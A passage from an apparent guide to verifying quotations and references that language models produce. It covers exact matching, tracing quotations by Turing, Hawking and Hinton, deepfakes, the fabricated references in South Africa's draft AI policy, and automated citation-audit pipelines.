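These results favor prompts that don't demand a fixed number of quotations and that allow the answer "this document doesn't discuss it". Zhang and colleagues also tried telling models that the quotations must support every point of a claim. With this instruction, most models chose quotations that supported the claims better, but the accuracy of their copying barely changed.

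### Checking for an exact match

An exact match check compares the quotation with the source character by character. For example, Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper titled "Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?" If the source has a straight apostrophe in "They're" and the draft has a curly one, the match fails.

| Change in the draft | Why the match fails | Does it matter? |
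|---|---|---|
| A curly apostrophe in "They're" | Computers store straight and curly apostrophes as different characters | No |
| An ellipsis in place of "When" | The source has a word there, not an ellipsis | Only if the omission changes the meaning |
| "Why" in place of "When" | The words differ | Yes |

The apostrophe is only a typographic difference, so a checking program can ignore it. Before comparing texts, Zhang and colleagues' program converts curly quotation marks and different kinds of dashes to plain ones, and ignores capitalization and extra spaces. Text copied from a PDF can also fail to match for other harmless reasons, such as a hyphen where a word breaks across two lines.

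Quotations with an ellipsis need more care. The same program splits the quotation at the ellipsis and checks that the pieces appear in the source in the same order, ignoring pieces shorter than ten characters. That is reasonable for scoring thousands of answers but too lenient for publication. The program could ignore the word "never", and it would accept a quotation that merges two pieces from opposite ends of the same section into one statement. The writer should read everything between the pieces before accepting the cut.

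The changed word is the most serious failure because it changes the title's question from whether models can tell when they are fabricating references to whether they understand why. Any added, missing or changed word or number should fail the check, and the writer should then copy the passage again from the source.

Programs that measure similarity can miss such a change. The quotation checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if it scores at least 80%. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. The real title has 62 characters, the altered one has 61, and 60 match, so the altered title scores 2 × 60 ÷ 123, or 98%.

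The checker can also mark an accurate quotation as inaccurate, because it compares the quotation with the whole passage. A 100-character quotation copied perfectly from a 1,000-character passage can score no more than 18%, which the checker labels "inaccurate".

An exact match shows that the words are in the document, but not who said them. A news article may quote several people, and an interview transcript includes the interviewer's questions, so the writer still has to check the speaker. Transcripts also contain mistakes, so the final check for a spoken remark is to listen to the recording at the saved timestamp.

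### Why a model's confirmation is weak evidence

A chatbot can't reliably confirm its own quotations without the source. Its answer comes from the same training that produced the quotation. If that training made a false quotation likely, it may also make "yes" a likely reply when a user asks whether the quotation is real.

The available evidence is indirect because it concerns references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well 12 models without web search could judge whether references were genuine. The models caught 48% to 92% of the false references but also rejected 5% to 70% of the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected few real references but missed more than half of the false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most false references and rejected 16% of the real ones. The models had not invented the false references themselves, so the test doesn't measure how well a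 model judges a line it has just written.

A chatbot may be more likely to accept a false quotation if the question includes an official-looking reference. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), attaching a citation to a claim raised the average rate of hallucinated answers across seven models, whether the citation was real or fabricated.

Asking the same question in new chats provides somewhat better evidence. In Naser's test, references that a model gave in at least two of three separate runs matched a real publication 88.9% of the time, leaving about one in nine without a match. Repeating the question is probably less useful for quotations, since a model can give the same popular misattribution every time.

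A model that has the document can check the quotation against it, but a text search is faster and doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### Copying reference details from a database

The details of a reference should also come from a bibliographic database rather than a model's output. The BibTeX study tested this with a program that takes a paper's identifier, web address or title and fetches the paper's record from such databases, without using a model to write it.

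In the one-step version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could use the program while searching the web and writing the entry. In the two-step version, each model first wrote its entry as usual. Software then fetched the record, and the model used it to revise the entry. The two-step version also included Gemini 3 Flash, which could not use the program alongside its own search.

| Result | One step (two models) | Two steps (three models) |
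|---|---|---|
| Correct details, before and after | 80.9% → 85.3% | 83.6% → 91.5% |
| Errors corrected | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct details made wrong or lost | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Two steps also worked better than one for the two models tested with both. GPT-5 got 92.5% of details right with two steps and 86.7% with one, and Claude got 87.2% and 84.0%.

The one-step version damaged 592 correct details. The two-step version damaged fewer, but Claude filled in only 32% of the missing details with it, compared with 43% with the one-step version. Details that belonged to a different paper were harder to fix, and the one-step version corrected only 15% of them.

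The researchers attribute the two-step version's advantage to separating the lookup from the writing. That is plausible, but the two-step version also had better information. Its software searched with the address or identifier in the study's own record of the paper, while in the one-step version the model had to find these itself. A writer who already has the paper open has the same advantage.

The program used much the same source as the study's answer key, which could have inflated the gains. However, the gains were larger in the three fields where the researchers had also checked the key against independent databases.

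In the one-step test, 18% of lookups for AI papers found no record, compared with 3% for quantum computing papers, because many AI papers are preprints or workshop papers. When there is no record, the writer has to copy the details from the paper's first page.

Where a record exists, the simplest method is to export it without letting a model rewrite it. The BibTeX study describes an earlier experiment in which exporting records directly from a computer science database produced fully correct entries 83% of the time, compared with 28% for a model using web search.

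### Keeping quotations intact during editing

Each saved quotation needs the exact words, the speaker, the source and a page number or timestamp. A copy of any web page used as a source is also useful, because pages change. Recording this takes a minute or two per quotation and makes later checks quick.

Those checks matter because a model can alter a genuine quotation when it rewrites the surrounding text, which is how Rosenbaum explained many of his errors. The BibTeX study suggests that even careful revision carries some risk, since models given the correct record still corrupted a few details that had been right.

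Telling the model to leave quotations alone is easy, but the writer still has to check that it did. It is safer, though slower, to ask for a list of suggested changes and make them by hand, which leaves the quotations untouched. The writer can also replace each quotation with a label such as "Q14" before pasting the text into the chatbot, then restore the quotation afterward. This prevents the model from altering the quotation, but also from fitting the surrounding sentence to it.

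Whichever method the writer uses, they should finish by going through the draft and looking up every passage in quotation marks in the saved file. Starting from the file instead would show which saved quotations have changed or disappeared, but it would miss any that the model had added.

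## Checking whether a quotation is real

Someone who finds a quotation in an article or a chatbot's answer usually has no saved source to compare it with. They have to trace it back to the occasion when the person said or wrote it. The quickest order is:

1. Search for a distinctive phrase of about five to eight words, in quotation marks.
2. Open the claimed source and find the words there.
3. If the words aren't there, or the quotation has no source, look for the earliest dated appearance.
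4. Compare versions that differ slightly.
5. Look for splices wherever the quotation has an ellipsis or a sentence break.
6. Ask the speaker, if the speaker is alive.

Many genuine quotations need only the first two steps. The search phrase should leave out anything in square brackets, because an editor added it. For example, Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes Hinton as saying that oil and asbestos companies "would have liked to [regulate themselves] as well". A search that includes the bracketed words could miss a transcript of what he said.

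A page that names a quotation's source doesn't prove that the quotation appears there. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* credits a line about "bad actors" to Hinton's New York Times interview about leaving Google, but the checker still has to open the interview to confirm it.

The third step uses the article's own date. Detrick's 2017 Fortune article, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, reports on a speech, but a web copy of it also shows headlines from April 2026 and placeholder stories from October 2025. Software that dates pages automatically could pick any of these dates.

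### Five verdicts

| Verdict | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The speaker used these words in this order | The original text or recording, with a page number or timestamp |
| Altered | The speaker said something close, but someone changed or cut words | The original passage and a list of the differences |
| Merged | The quotation joins pieces of separate statements | The source of each piece, and a note of any piece without one |
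| Not found | The checker found no original | A list of the places searched, including the claimed source |
| Denied by the speaker | The speaker says the words aren't theirs | The speaker's reply to the exact wording |

These verdicts cover only the wording of a quotation. A confirmed quotation can still be attributed to the wrong book or year, so the checker should record the correct source separately.

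"Fabricated" isn't on the list because a search can rarely prove that someone never said something. But if a quotation is attributed to a specific book and the whole book is searchable, a search can show that the words aren't in it.

A speaker's denial is strong evidence that a quotation is fabricated. Kara Swisher, for example, told the New York Times that she had never said the line attributed to her in Rosenbaum's book. But people forget what they said in old interviews, so a genuine recording outweighs a denial. The speaker should see the full wording and the claimed source, because someone asked only about the general idea may answer "that sounds like me" even if they never said it.

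A search for a quotation can also fail because nobody was being quoted. In the first of his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave what he called a widely accepted definition of human intelligence from the 1950s, but he named no source. McCarty (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, posted the text to a mailing list of scholars, with the definition in quotation marks, and asked whether anyone recognized it. Russell then defined machine intelligence in almost the same words, also in quotation marks, which suggests that he phrased both definitions himself and that the marks only set them off. Until someone finds a 1950s source, a writer can quote the definition as Russell's but not as a historical one.

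### Turing on machines taking control

Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* gives the popular version of Turing's warning. It quotes him as saying in a 1951 talk that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and ends the sentence there.

The quotation's year is right, and its words appear in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". But the quotation leaves out the end of Turing's sentence, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". *Erewhon* is an 1872 satirical novel about a country that has banned machines.

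The popular version also leaves out how Turing set up the idea. He asked his audience to assume "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible, and considered what would follow. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and joked that they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. Historians still disagree about how serious he was, and his reference to a satire is part of the evidence. "Altered" is a better verdict than "confirmed" because the popular version puts a period where words were cut, and the missing words affect how people read the line.

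Information Age also quotes the end of Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", as "We can see only a short distance ahead". Turing wrote "We can only see a short distance ahead". The verdict is the same, but the error is harmless because it doesn't change the meaning.

A more serious error is to place the warning itself in the 1950 paper, which doesn't contain it. A British newspaper column about Russell's Reith Lectures did this. It also printed two sentences from Turing's talk as one continuous quotation, the first about machines outstripping "our feeble powers" and the second about their taking control. The talk has another sentence between them, in which Turing says that the machines wouldn't die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". The column has no ellipsis to mark the gap, so a reader can find the omission only by checking the original.

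Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), another article about the lectures, goes further by introducing the 1950 paper and then quoting Turing three times in a row, with "he said at the time" after the first quotation and "he concluded" before the last.

| Words in Prospect | Where Turing wrote them |
|---|---|
| "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" |
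| "and then where should we be?" | "Can Digital Computers Think?" |
| "we should have to expect the machines to take control" | "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", two sentences after the first piece |

The second source is easy to confirm. The full text of *Can Digital Computers Think?* has the question near the end, where Turing discusses why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. He adds that even if people could keep control by turning off the power, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

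Prospect puts each of the three pieces in its own quotation marks, and the words inside them are accurate. The verdict is still "merged" because the article presents them as one train of thought from one occasion. A reader would think that Turing asked where a smarter machine would leave us and answered that it would take control, but he gave that answer in a different talk.

Turing's talks *Can Digital Computers Think?* and *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* are easy to confuse because both were for BBC radio in 1951. The first was broadcast on May 15 and repeated on July 3, according to an introduction to the talk. The Turing archive lists the second as a lecture to the "'51 Society" in Manchester, which was a BBC discussion program, according to an introduction to that talk. A footnote that reads only "BBC broadcast, 1951" could therefore refer to either.

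Online texts of the talks can contain errors too. The copy of "Can Digital Computers Think?" used above has Turing defending "the view which I told myself", where he clearly meant "hold". The archive has the typescript of *Can digital computers think?* (1951), with handwritten annotations. A careful writer would quote from that, although it shows only what Turing planned to say. Nobody kept a recording of the broadcast, and The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* notes that there is no known recording of his voice.

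### Telling an old error from a new invention

People made these mistakes about Turing about a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If a chatbot now places the warning in the 1950 paper, a search limited to dates before that release will find the same error. The misattribution therefore probably came from the model's training data, although the search can't show which pages it came from.

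Two writers who make the same mistake about the same lectures may also have had a common source. Russell could have given the wrong year, or one or both writers could have introduced it. The BBC offers transcripts of the lectures, so a checker can find out whether the mistake was Russell's.

The wording of a newly invented quotation doesn't appear in any earlier source, and its phrases don't come from anything the speaker said. The false comments on Grokipedia attributed to Emily Bell, for instance, can't be older than Grokipedia. If the phrases do come from genuine statements but nobody had combined them before, the quotation is probably a new merge.

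Dates are less helpful when the false version of a quotation first appears after 2022. By then either a person or a model could have written it, and a checker may not be able to tell which.

### Hawking's warnings

Hawking warned about AI several times and reused phrases. He gave his best-known warning in a BBC interview in December 2014. When the New York Post repeated it in 2023, Snopes (2023) traced it to that interview and rated it correctly attributed.

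Earlier that year Hawking had published an article with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In November 2017 he spoke about the subject again at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. A less familiar speech he gave at the opening of a research center in Cambridge in October 2016 shares wording with both.

| Occasion | Wording that helps identify it |
|---|---|
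| Article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014 | "the biggest event in human history"; "it might also be the last" |
| BBC interview, 2014 | "could spell the end of the human race"; "take off on its own" |
| Cambridge speech, 2016 | "the biggest event in the history of our civilisation"; "could also be the last" |
| Lisbon speech, 2017 | "the biggest event in the history of our civilization. Or the worst." |

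A merged quotation would contain phrases from two rows. For example, one that began with "human history" and ended with "Or the worst" would combine the 2014 article with the Lisbon speech. One that went from either phrase to "the end of the human race" would also include part of the BBC interview.

However, a checker who knew only the 2014 article and the Lisbon speech would see "our civilisation" next to "the last" and conclude that someone had merged the two, when Hawking had used both phrases together in the 2016 Cambridge speech. Before deciding that a quotation was merged, a checker should therefore search for the combined wording, in case the speaker used it on another occasion.

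Some phrases can't show which speech a quotation came from, because the speaker used them more than once. Snopes, citing a CNBC report, quotes Hawking as warning in Lisbon of "new ways for the few to oppress the many", but he had already said the same in Cambridge.

Two websites quote the same passage of the BBC interview differently. A quotations site at American University follows "the end of the human race" with an ellipsis and then "It would take off on its own". Snopes begins that second sentence with "Once humans develop artificial intelligence". The two versions are consistent if the ellipsis replaces that opening clause, and the cut would then be harmless because the previous sentence already says what "it" is. A checker can confirm this against the recording, but one who has only the two web pages should report the difference rather than pick the smoother version.

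The 2014 article had four authors, so crediting its wording to Hawking alone leaves out the other three. Detrick summarizes a Wired interview in which Hawking said that AI would eventually replace humans entirely. That sentence is Detrick's paraphrase, so it doesn't belong in quotation marks as Hawking's words.

### Checking what Hinton said aloud

Many of Hinton's warnings come from interviews, so the checker needs the full recording. The broadcaster's own website is the best place to start looking for the program, interviewer and date. The publication date may differ from the interview date. Hinton's *BBC Newsnight* interview came out on January 20, 2026, but the BBC had recorded it earlier that month, according to Newsbomb's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε*.

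If there is a transcript, the checker can search it for a few words of the quotation to find the approximate place in the recording. The checker should then listen from the interviewer's question to the end of the answer. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He replied that it was "somewhere between 1% and 100%" and "not inconceivable". Quoting only "not inconceivable" would be accurate, but it would hide that he had just declined to give a useful number.

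Numbers need the same care. In the Guardian interview that Common Dreams reported, Hinton used a 10% possibility of a bus crashing to explain why people should take a serious risk seriously. The figure wasn't his estimate for AI.

The recording also shows who was speaking. In 2023 Hinton complained about a CBC headline that followed his warning that AI could wipe out humans with a journalist's remark about making money in the meantime.

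If a transcript differs from the recording, the recording is authoritative. Leaving out an "um" or a repeated word doesn't normally change whether a quotation counts as real, but replacing a word does.

A clip is a weaker source than a full interview because someone has chosen where it starts and stops. Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns real threat not killer robots* (2025) is based on an interview clip shared on Reddit. The clip may well be genuine, but the next step is to find the interview it came from.

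#### Translations and similar interviews

Foreign news sites often translate Hinton's remarks, and translating them back into English rarely recovers his words. In November 2026 the Guardian published another interview with him. In Romanian, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports him denying that he is a "catastrofist", while Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* uses "pesimist". Both articles put the word in quotation marks. The Greek site iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* keeps an English word, "doomers", which is probably close to what he said.

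The same sites quote Hinton as saying that people might have been better off if they had never developed AI. iefimerida words the quotation differently in its headline, its first sentence and the body of the article, each time in quotation marks, so the three versions can't all be exact translations of one sentence.

Translations of a remark Hinton made in May 2023 show how far wording can drift. Speaking of machines that can set their own subgoals, he warned that "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble". Știrile ProTV, in Romanian, and iefimerida, in Greek, both changed "things" to "systems". The Greek version keeps the idea of being carried away, but the Romanian version describes the systems as "preoccupied" with control. A writer who finds a remark only in translation should report it without quotation marks until they find the original English.

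Another problem is that remarks from interviews given close together can be merged. Hinton also spoke to Channel 4 News in November 2026, as 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reported in Bulgarian. In both that interview and the Guardian's, he compared an incident involving AI agents and the website Hugging Face to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and predicted that AI would have its own Chernobyl. Mediafax's translation of the Guardian remark includes a deadline, the end of this year or next year, but 24 Chasa's translation of the Channel 4 remark doesn't. A quotation that combines the Guardian deadline with the Channel 4 wording is probably merged, but confirming that requires checking both English originals.

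### What synthetic video adds

Until recently, a video of someone saying the words was enough to confirm a quotation, but now the video may be fake. The documented cases below aren't about AI risk, but the methods used in them would also work on Hinton, who has given hours of filmed interviews.

The hardest fakes to spot start from real footage. The Daily Dot describes a clip of Bill Gates that used AI to alter the speech in an Australian television interview. The room, clothes and interviewer were real, so finding an interview that looked the same would have seemed to confirm the quotation. The original upload by ABC News Australia showed that neither Gates nor the interviewer had made the comments in the clip. The checker has to compare the words at the same point in both videos.

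A high position in search results doesn't prove that a video is real either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fake Nvidia GTC stream hosting deepfake Jensen Huang crypto scam*, YouTube promoted a fake stream of Nvidia's chief executive above the company's real event. The fake drew about 100,000 viewers, five times as many as the real one. A plausible channel name isn't proof either, since the fake stream's channel was called "NVIDIA Live".

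Even the speaker's own account can contain fake speech. In October 2025 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warned people about AI-generated videos by sharing one of himself claiming that the Earth is flat (OECD, *Neil deGrasse Tyson Demonstrates Dangers of AI Deepfakes with Viral Video*, 2025). Someone who traced a short clip of the claim back to Tyson would have to watch the rest of the video to learn that it was a demonstration.

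Asking the speaker can help identify a fake recording. The Daily Dot reports that the actor Terry Crews was impressed by a science video and texted Neil deGrasse Tyson about it, but Tyson had never made it. But a speaker can also dismiss an embarrassing real recording as a fake. Checking the broadcaster's original helps detect both fakes and false denials.

In 2024 Hinton said he had once hoped to label AI-generated material, but now thought it more plausible to prove that real material is real. 105.9 The Region's *Fake content is getting harder to detect but Hinton has an idea* (2024) quotes him describing a check that involves "taking a code in them and going to some websites" to see the same thing there. Without such a code, a checker can do roughly the same by going directly to the broadcaster's site and finding the interview.

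No such comparison is possible for Turing because there is no known recording of his voice, so any audio of him giving the 1951 talks must be a performance or a fake. The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018) is an honest performance, a modern reading from his script. If someone cut a clip from it and removed the explanation, a listener could mistake the reader's voice for Turing's.

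### How a checker can get it wrong

Counting search results is probably the most common way people mistakenly confirm a false quotation. A hundred pages with the same line may all have copied one page, in which case they are no better evidence than that page alone. Only pages whose writers heard the remark or read the original count as separate confirmations. The Romanian and Greek reports of Hinton's November interview all depend on the Guardian, so they are not three separate confirmations.

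A chatbot's confirmation has the same weakness, even when the chatbot searches the web, unless the answer leads to a source that the checker can open. An AI summary above the search results doesn't count as that source, even when it names the right interview.

A quotation can be genuine even if a search doesn't find it. Books, old broadcasts and newspaper archives may be offline, behind a paywall, or online only as scanned images whose text may not be searchable. Spelling or wording can also differ between sources. For example, The Aperiodical leaves the word "Digital" out of the title of Turing's broadcast, so a search for the exact title could miss it.

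A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication when the original would be online and when a larger share of the quotations being checked are fabricated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 quotations are fabricated and searches find 90% of the genuine ones. The searches will miss 95 genuine quotations and all 50 fabricated ones, so about a third of the quotations not found will be fabricated. If most of the sources are offline and searches find only 40% of the genuine quotations, they will miss 570 genuine ones, and only 8% of the quotations not found will be fabricated.

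| Base rate | Searches find 90% of genuine quotations | Searches find 40% of genuine quotations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fabricated | 34% of those not found are fabricated | 8% |
| 50% fabricated | 91% | 63% |

A failed search is stronger evidence against some quotations than others, as two hypothetical cases show. If a recent AI-written article quotes Hinton from a supposed television interview, and the broadcaster's full transcript doesn't contain the words, the quotation is very likely false. If a historian's book from the 1980s quotes a letter by Turing, finding nothing online means little, and the next step is to look up the archive reference in the book's notes.

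A "not found" result needs a record of the phrases tried, the sites and archives covered, and the date of the search. Someone with access to a library or a broadcaster's archive can then start where the first checker stopped.

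## Checking references, one by one and in bulk

A reference is usually easier to check than a quotation because it names a place to look. The check has four steps:

1. Open the identifier, if there is one, and see which work it leads to.
2. Compare that work's title and its whole list of authors with the reference.
3. If the identifier is missing or leads elsewhere, search for the title, then look in the named journal or conference proceedings at the volume and pages given.
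4. Read the relevant part of the work and judge whether it supports the claim.

Journal articles usually have a DOI, a permanent code that links to the publisher's page. Opening the link takes seconds, but a working link shows only that the DOI belongs to some work, which may not be the one cited. Sakai and colleagues document a paper at EMNLP 2025 that cited a nonexistent article, "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". The link opened a real but unrelated paper about a language model called Canine.

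The comparison in the second step has to cover every author. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference that had the title and conference of a real paper but listed four authors who did not write it. The page number was also wrong, since no paper in those proceedings starts on page 974. A search for the title alone would have seemed to confirm this reference.

The third step needs both a web search for the title, which can find a real paper cited with the wrong volume number, and a search of the journal, which can find a real paper that the search engine hasn't listed. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* describes a false reference to "Momentum-space topology in materials", supposedly by T. Holder and others in volume 12 of Nature Communications. Tobias Holder has published in that journal on related subjects, so the reference would look right to a physicist. But the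 journal has no such paper, and a web search for the title finds nothing close.

In *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (2026), the business lecturer Faith Jeremiah points out that Google Scholar's updates can take six to nine months, a year or longer. This delay matters for AI risk, where many cited works are recent. A scholarly index may never list a policy report or blog post, so it is better to look for these on the website of the organization or author.

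A Google Scholar entry doesn't prove that a work exists. Some entries exist only because other papers cite the title, and researchers have found AI-generated papers listed among the real ones. Jeremiah recommends treating Google Scholar as a starting point and confirming the paper on the publisher's page or in a trusted index such as PubMed. If it's still unclear whether the paper is real, the journal's editor can usually confirm.

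### Telling the errors apart

| What the checker finds | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No such work in the named journal or anywhere else | Fabricated citation | Remove it and find real support for the claim, or drop the claim |
| A real work with the wrong authors, title or identifier | Corrupted reference | Copy the details again from the publisher's page |
| A real work with a slightly different year or venue | Usually harmless | Cite the version actually used |
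| A real work that doesn't support the sentence | Unsupported citation | Change the claim or find another source |

Differences in year or venue are common because AI researchers often post a preprint one year and publish the paper at a conference the next, and each date is right for its version. Names also vary. A sample report in *RefChecker*, Russinovich's documentation for the checking program of that name, marks "Minh-Thang Luong" as an error because the database has "Thang Luong", though anyone who knows the field would recognize the same researcher.

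In the same sample, a reference to a famous paper on image recognition has a DOI ending in 91 instead of 90. This error looks smaller but is more serious. The paper is real and its authors are listed correctly, but a reader who follows the DOI won't reach it.

The boundary between a corrupted reference and a fabricated citation is less clear. Someone auditing how often models invent things can reasonably count a real title with invented authors as hallucinated. But an editor checking one manuscript can repair the reference if it's clear which real work the writer meant and that work supports the claim. If several works might fit, only the writer can say which one they read, and they may not have read any of them.

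References can also contain errors that have nothing to do with chatbots. Reference managers, the programs researchers use to store and format references, can import wrong details from web pages. Jeremiah mentions a bug in one of them, Mendeley, that showed the same references in different browser tabs. A wrong author or year is therefore weak evidence that the writer used AI.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

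South Africa's cabinet approved the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment, and the government published it on April 10. The draft proposed an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. It ended with 67 references.

News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of them were made up. All five of its examples, listed here, are false:

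| False reference | Supposed journal | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|
| "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI" | AI Policy Journal | No evidence that the journal exists |
| "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa" | South African Journal of Philosophy | The managing editor said the journal never published it |
| "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa" | Journal of African Law | The article isn't in the issue cited |
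| "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies" | AI & Society | The editor-in-chief couldn't locate it |
| "The Impact of AI on Social Justice ..." | Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy | The managing editor confirmed that no such article exists |

Four of the five journals are real, so a reader who recognized their names would have had little reason to be suspicious. The reporters got their strongest evidence by writing to the editors. Johan Fourie, an economic historian, also helped them by looking for three of the articles, but he couldn't find them. He then asked an AI tool, which didn't find them either. The AI search added little evidence, because AI tools often fail to find real papers.

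News24 couldn't establish the exact number of false references. Some entries were submissions to a government inquiry or other documents that weren't journal articles. The activist Zackie Achmat published part of a letter that named six false sources, and TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces it. Four of the six are also among News24's examples, and the two lists together contain seven. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, later spoke of "a maximum of six", but given the seven listed, "at least six" is safer than "six".

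The department at first called the errors "minor referencing discrepancies" and said they didn't affect the policy's substance. On April 26, Malatsi withdrew the draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Malatsi's position is easier to defend because, although a claim can be true even if its reference is false, a reader of the draft couldn't tell which claims rested on real research.

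In May, Malatsi told a parliamentary committee that the department had learned of the problem from the press. *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé* quotes him as blaming "a massive oversight" and undisclosed use of AI in drafting the policy, "most importantly in the references". His statement doesn't establish that AI wrote the whole policy, although TechnoMag's headline implies that it did. The department suspended two officials during its investigation and appointed a panel of experts, whose tasks include authenticating the references.

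The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on June 12. ITWeb reported that the department then planned to give cabinet a revised draft by November and publish it in January 2027. By September, the promised date had moved to March 2027, almost a year after the first draft, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026).

### How many references to spot-check

An official with an hour to spare before publication might have looked up ten references at random. Six of the 67 references were false, so the chance that the first one picked is genuine is 61/67. If it is, the chance for the second is 60/66, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 36% chance that the check would have missed all six false references.

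| References checked, out of 67 | Chance of missing all six false ones | Chance of missing a single false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 93% |
| 10 | 36% | 85% |
| 20 | 11% | 70% |
| 26 | 5% | 61% |

If seven references were false, checking 10 would leave a 30% chance of missing all seven, and checking 20 would leave a 7% chance.

A spot check is a reasonable way to find out whether a reference list has a serious problem, but it can miss a few fabricated citations. If the checker finds one, they should go through the whole list, because whatever produced that citation probably produced others.

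Checkers should choose references at random or deliberately, rather than just taking the first few. In the letter that TechnoMag reproduces, the six false sources are numbers 5, 9, 10, 19, 22 and 56 in the reference list. Checking the first ten references would have found three of them, and checking the last ten would have found none.

Checking one kind of reference can work better than picking from the whole list at random. All seven of the false references named in the two lists were supposed to be journal articles. If 30 of the 67 references were journal articles (an invented figure) and six of those were false, a random check of ten journal articles would miss all six only 7% of the time, compared with 36% for ten references of any kind. Journal articles are also quick to look up. But a check limited to them would never find an invented report or book, so it makes sense to include a few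 reports and books too.

### How the automated pipelines work

One person can check 67 references in a day or two, but not the hundreds of thousands in a large conference's papers. Software first splits each reference into its title, authors and other details (parsing), then looks for a match in publication databases. It runs a wider search for references it can't match. In careful audits, people review those that still have no match.

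#### Parsing

Parsing errors can ruin an audit. İlter's original 17% figure for untraceable citations was largely due to them. In the revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter read the references in the same 50 surveys from their source files instead of their PDFs and checked them again, partly by hand. None of the 939 citations İlter had first called phantoms was fabricated.

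The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). Nine of them were in papers from which the first version had failed to extract any citations. The faulty parser had therefore missed most of the real cases, in addition to raising hundreds of false alarms.

Zhao and colleagues also used source files where they could, for 61% of the arXiv papers. For the rest they used GROBID, a program that extracts references from PDFs.

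#### Matching and searching

Zhao and colleagues first looked up each title in an index they had built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The software accepted titles that were similar enough, and it matched 95.1% of references. The remaining 4.9% was far more than anyone would expect to be fabricated.

When the researchers examined some of the unmatched references by hand, most turned out to be news stories, websites and other nonacademic sources, or titles that the software had parsed badly. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the nonacademic entries, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. The model then extracted the remaining titles again, and a second lookup cut the share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar. They used the model only to sort and clean the text, not to determine whether a work existed, so any false title it let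 through still had to pass a lookup.

RefChecker relies more on a model's judgment. It compares each reference with up to five databases and selects it for closer inspection in any of these cases:

- None of the databases has the work.
- The reference lists three or more authors, and fewer than 60% of them match.
- The DOI or arXiv number belongs to a different paper.
- The web address is broken or leads to something else.

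For example, a reference with five authors passes the second test if at least three of them are right. A wrong year or a different venue alone doesn't trigger an inspection.

A language model then searches the web for the exact title and authors and rates the reference as a likely, uncertain or unlikely fabrication. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four cents per paper in one scan of a conference. According to the program's documentation, GPT-4o, one of the models it can use to read complicated reference lists, may invent DOIs.

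In their audit of biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues instead began by looking up the record for each reference's identifier and comparing it with the reference. They then searched four databases for the titles of only those references that didn't match, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains.

Looking up a reference by its identifier catches a working DOI attached to the wrong paper, but it can't check a reference that has no identifier. This excluded about 28 million of the 126 million references in the biomedical audit, according to figures in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Searching by title covers nearly every reference, but it accepts a real title with invented authors.

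Comparing authors doesn't always close that gap. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and automated author comparison flagged only two of those nine.

#### Manual review

Sakai and colleagues used software to flag any reference whose title was less than 90% similar to every title in their databases. A 60-character title could differ by six characters without being flagged. They then checked the flagged references in 2,950 papers by hand, using whatever link, page number or venue each one gave. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if they couldn't find the paper, or if the closest one they found differed in at least two important details. They stopped checking each paper once they had confirmed one hallucinated reference.

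Their results show which flags deserve attention first:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers flagged | Share with a confirmed hallucination |
|---|---|---|
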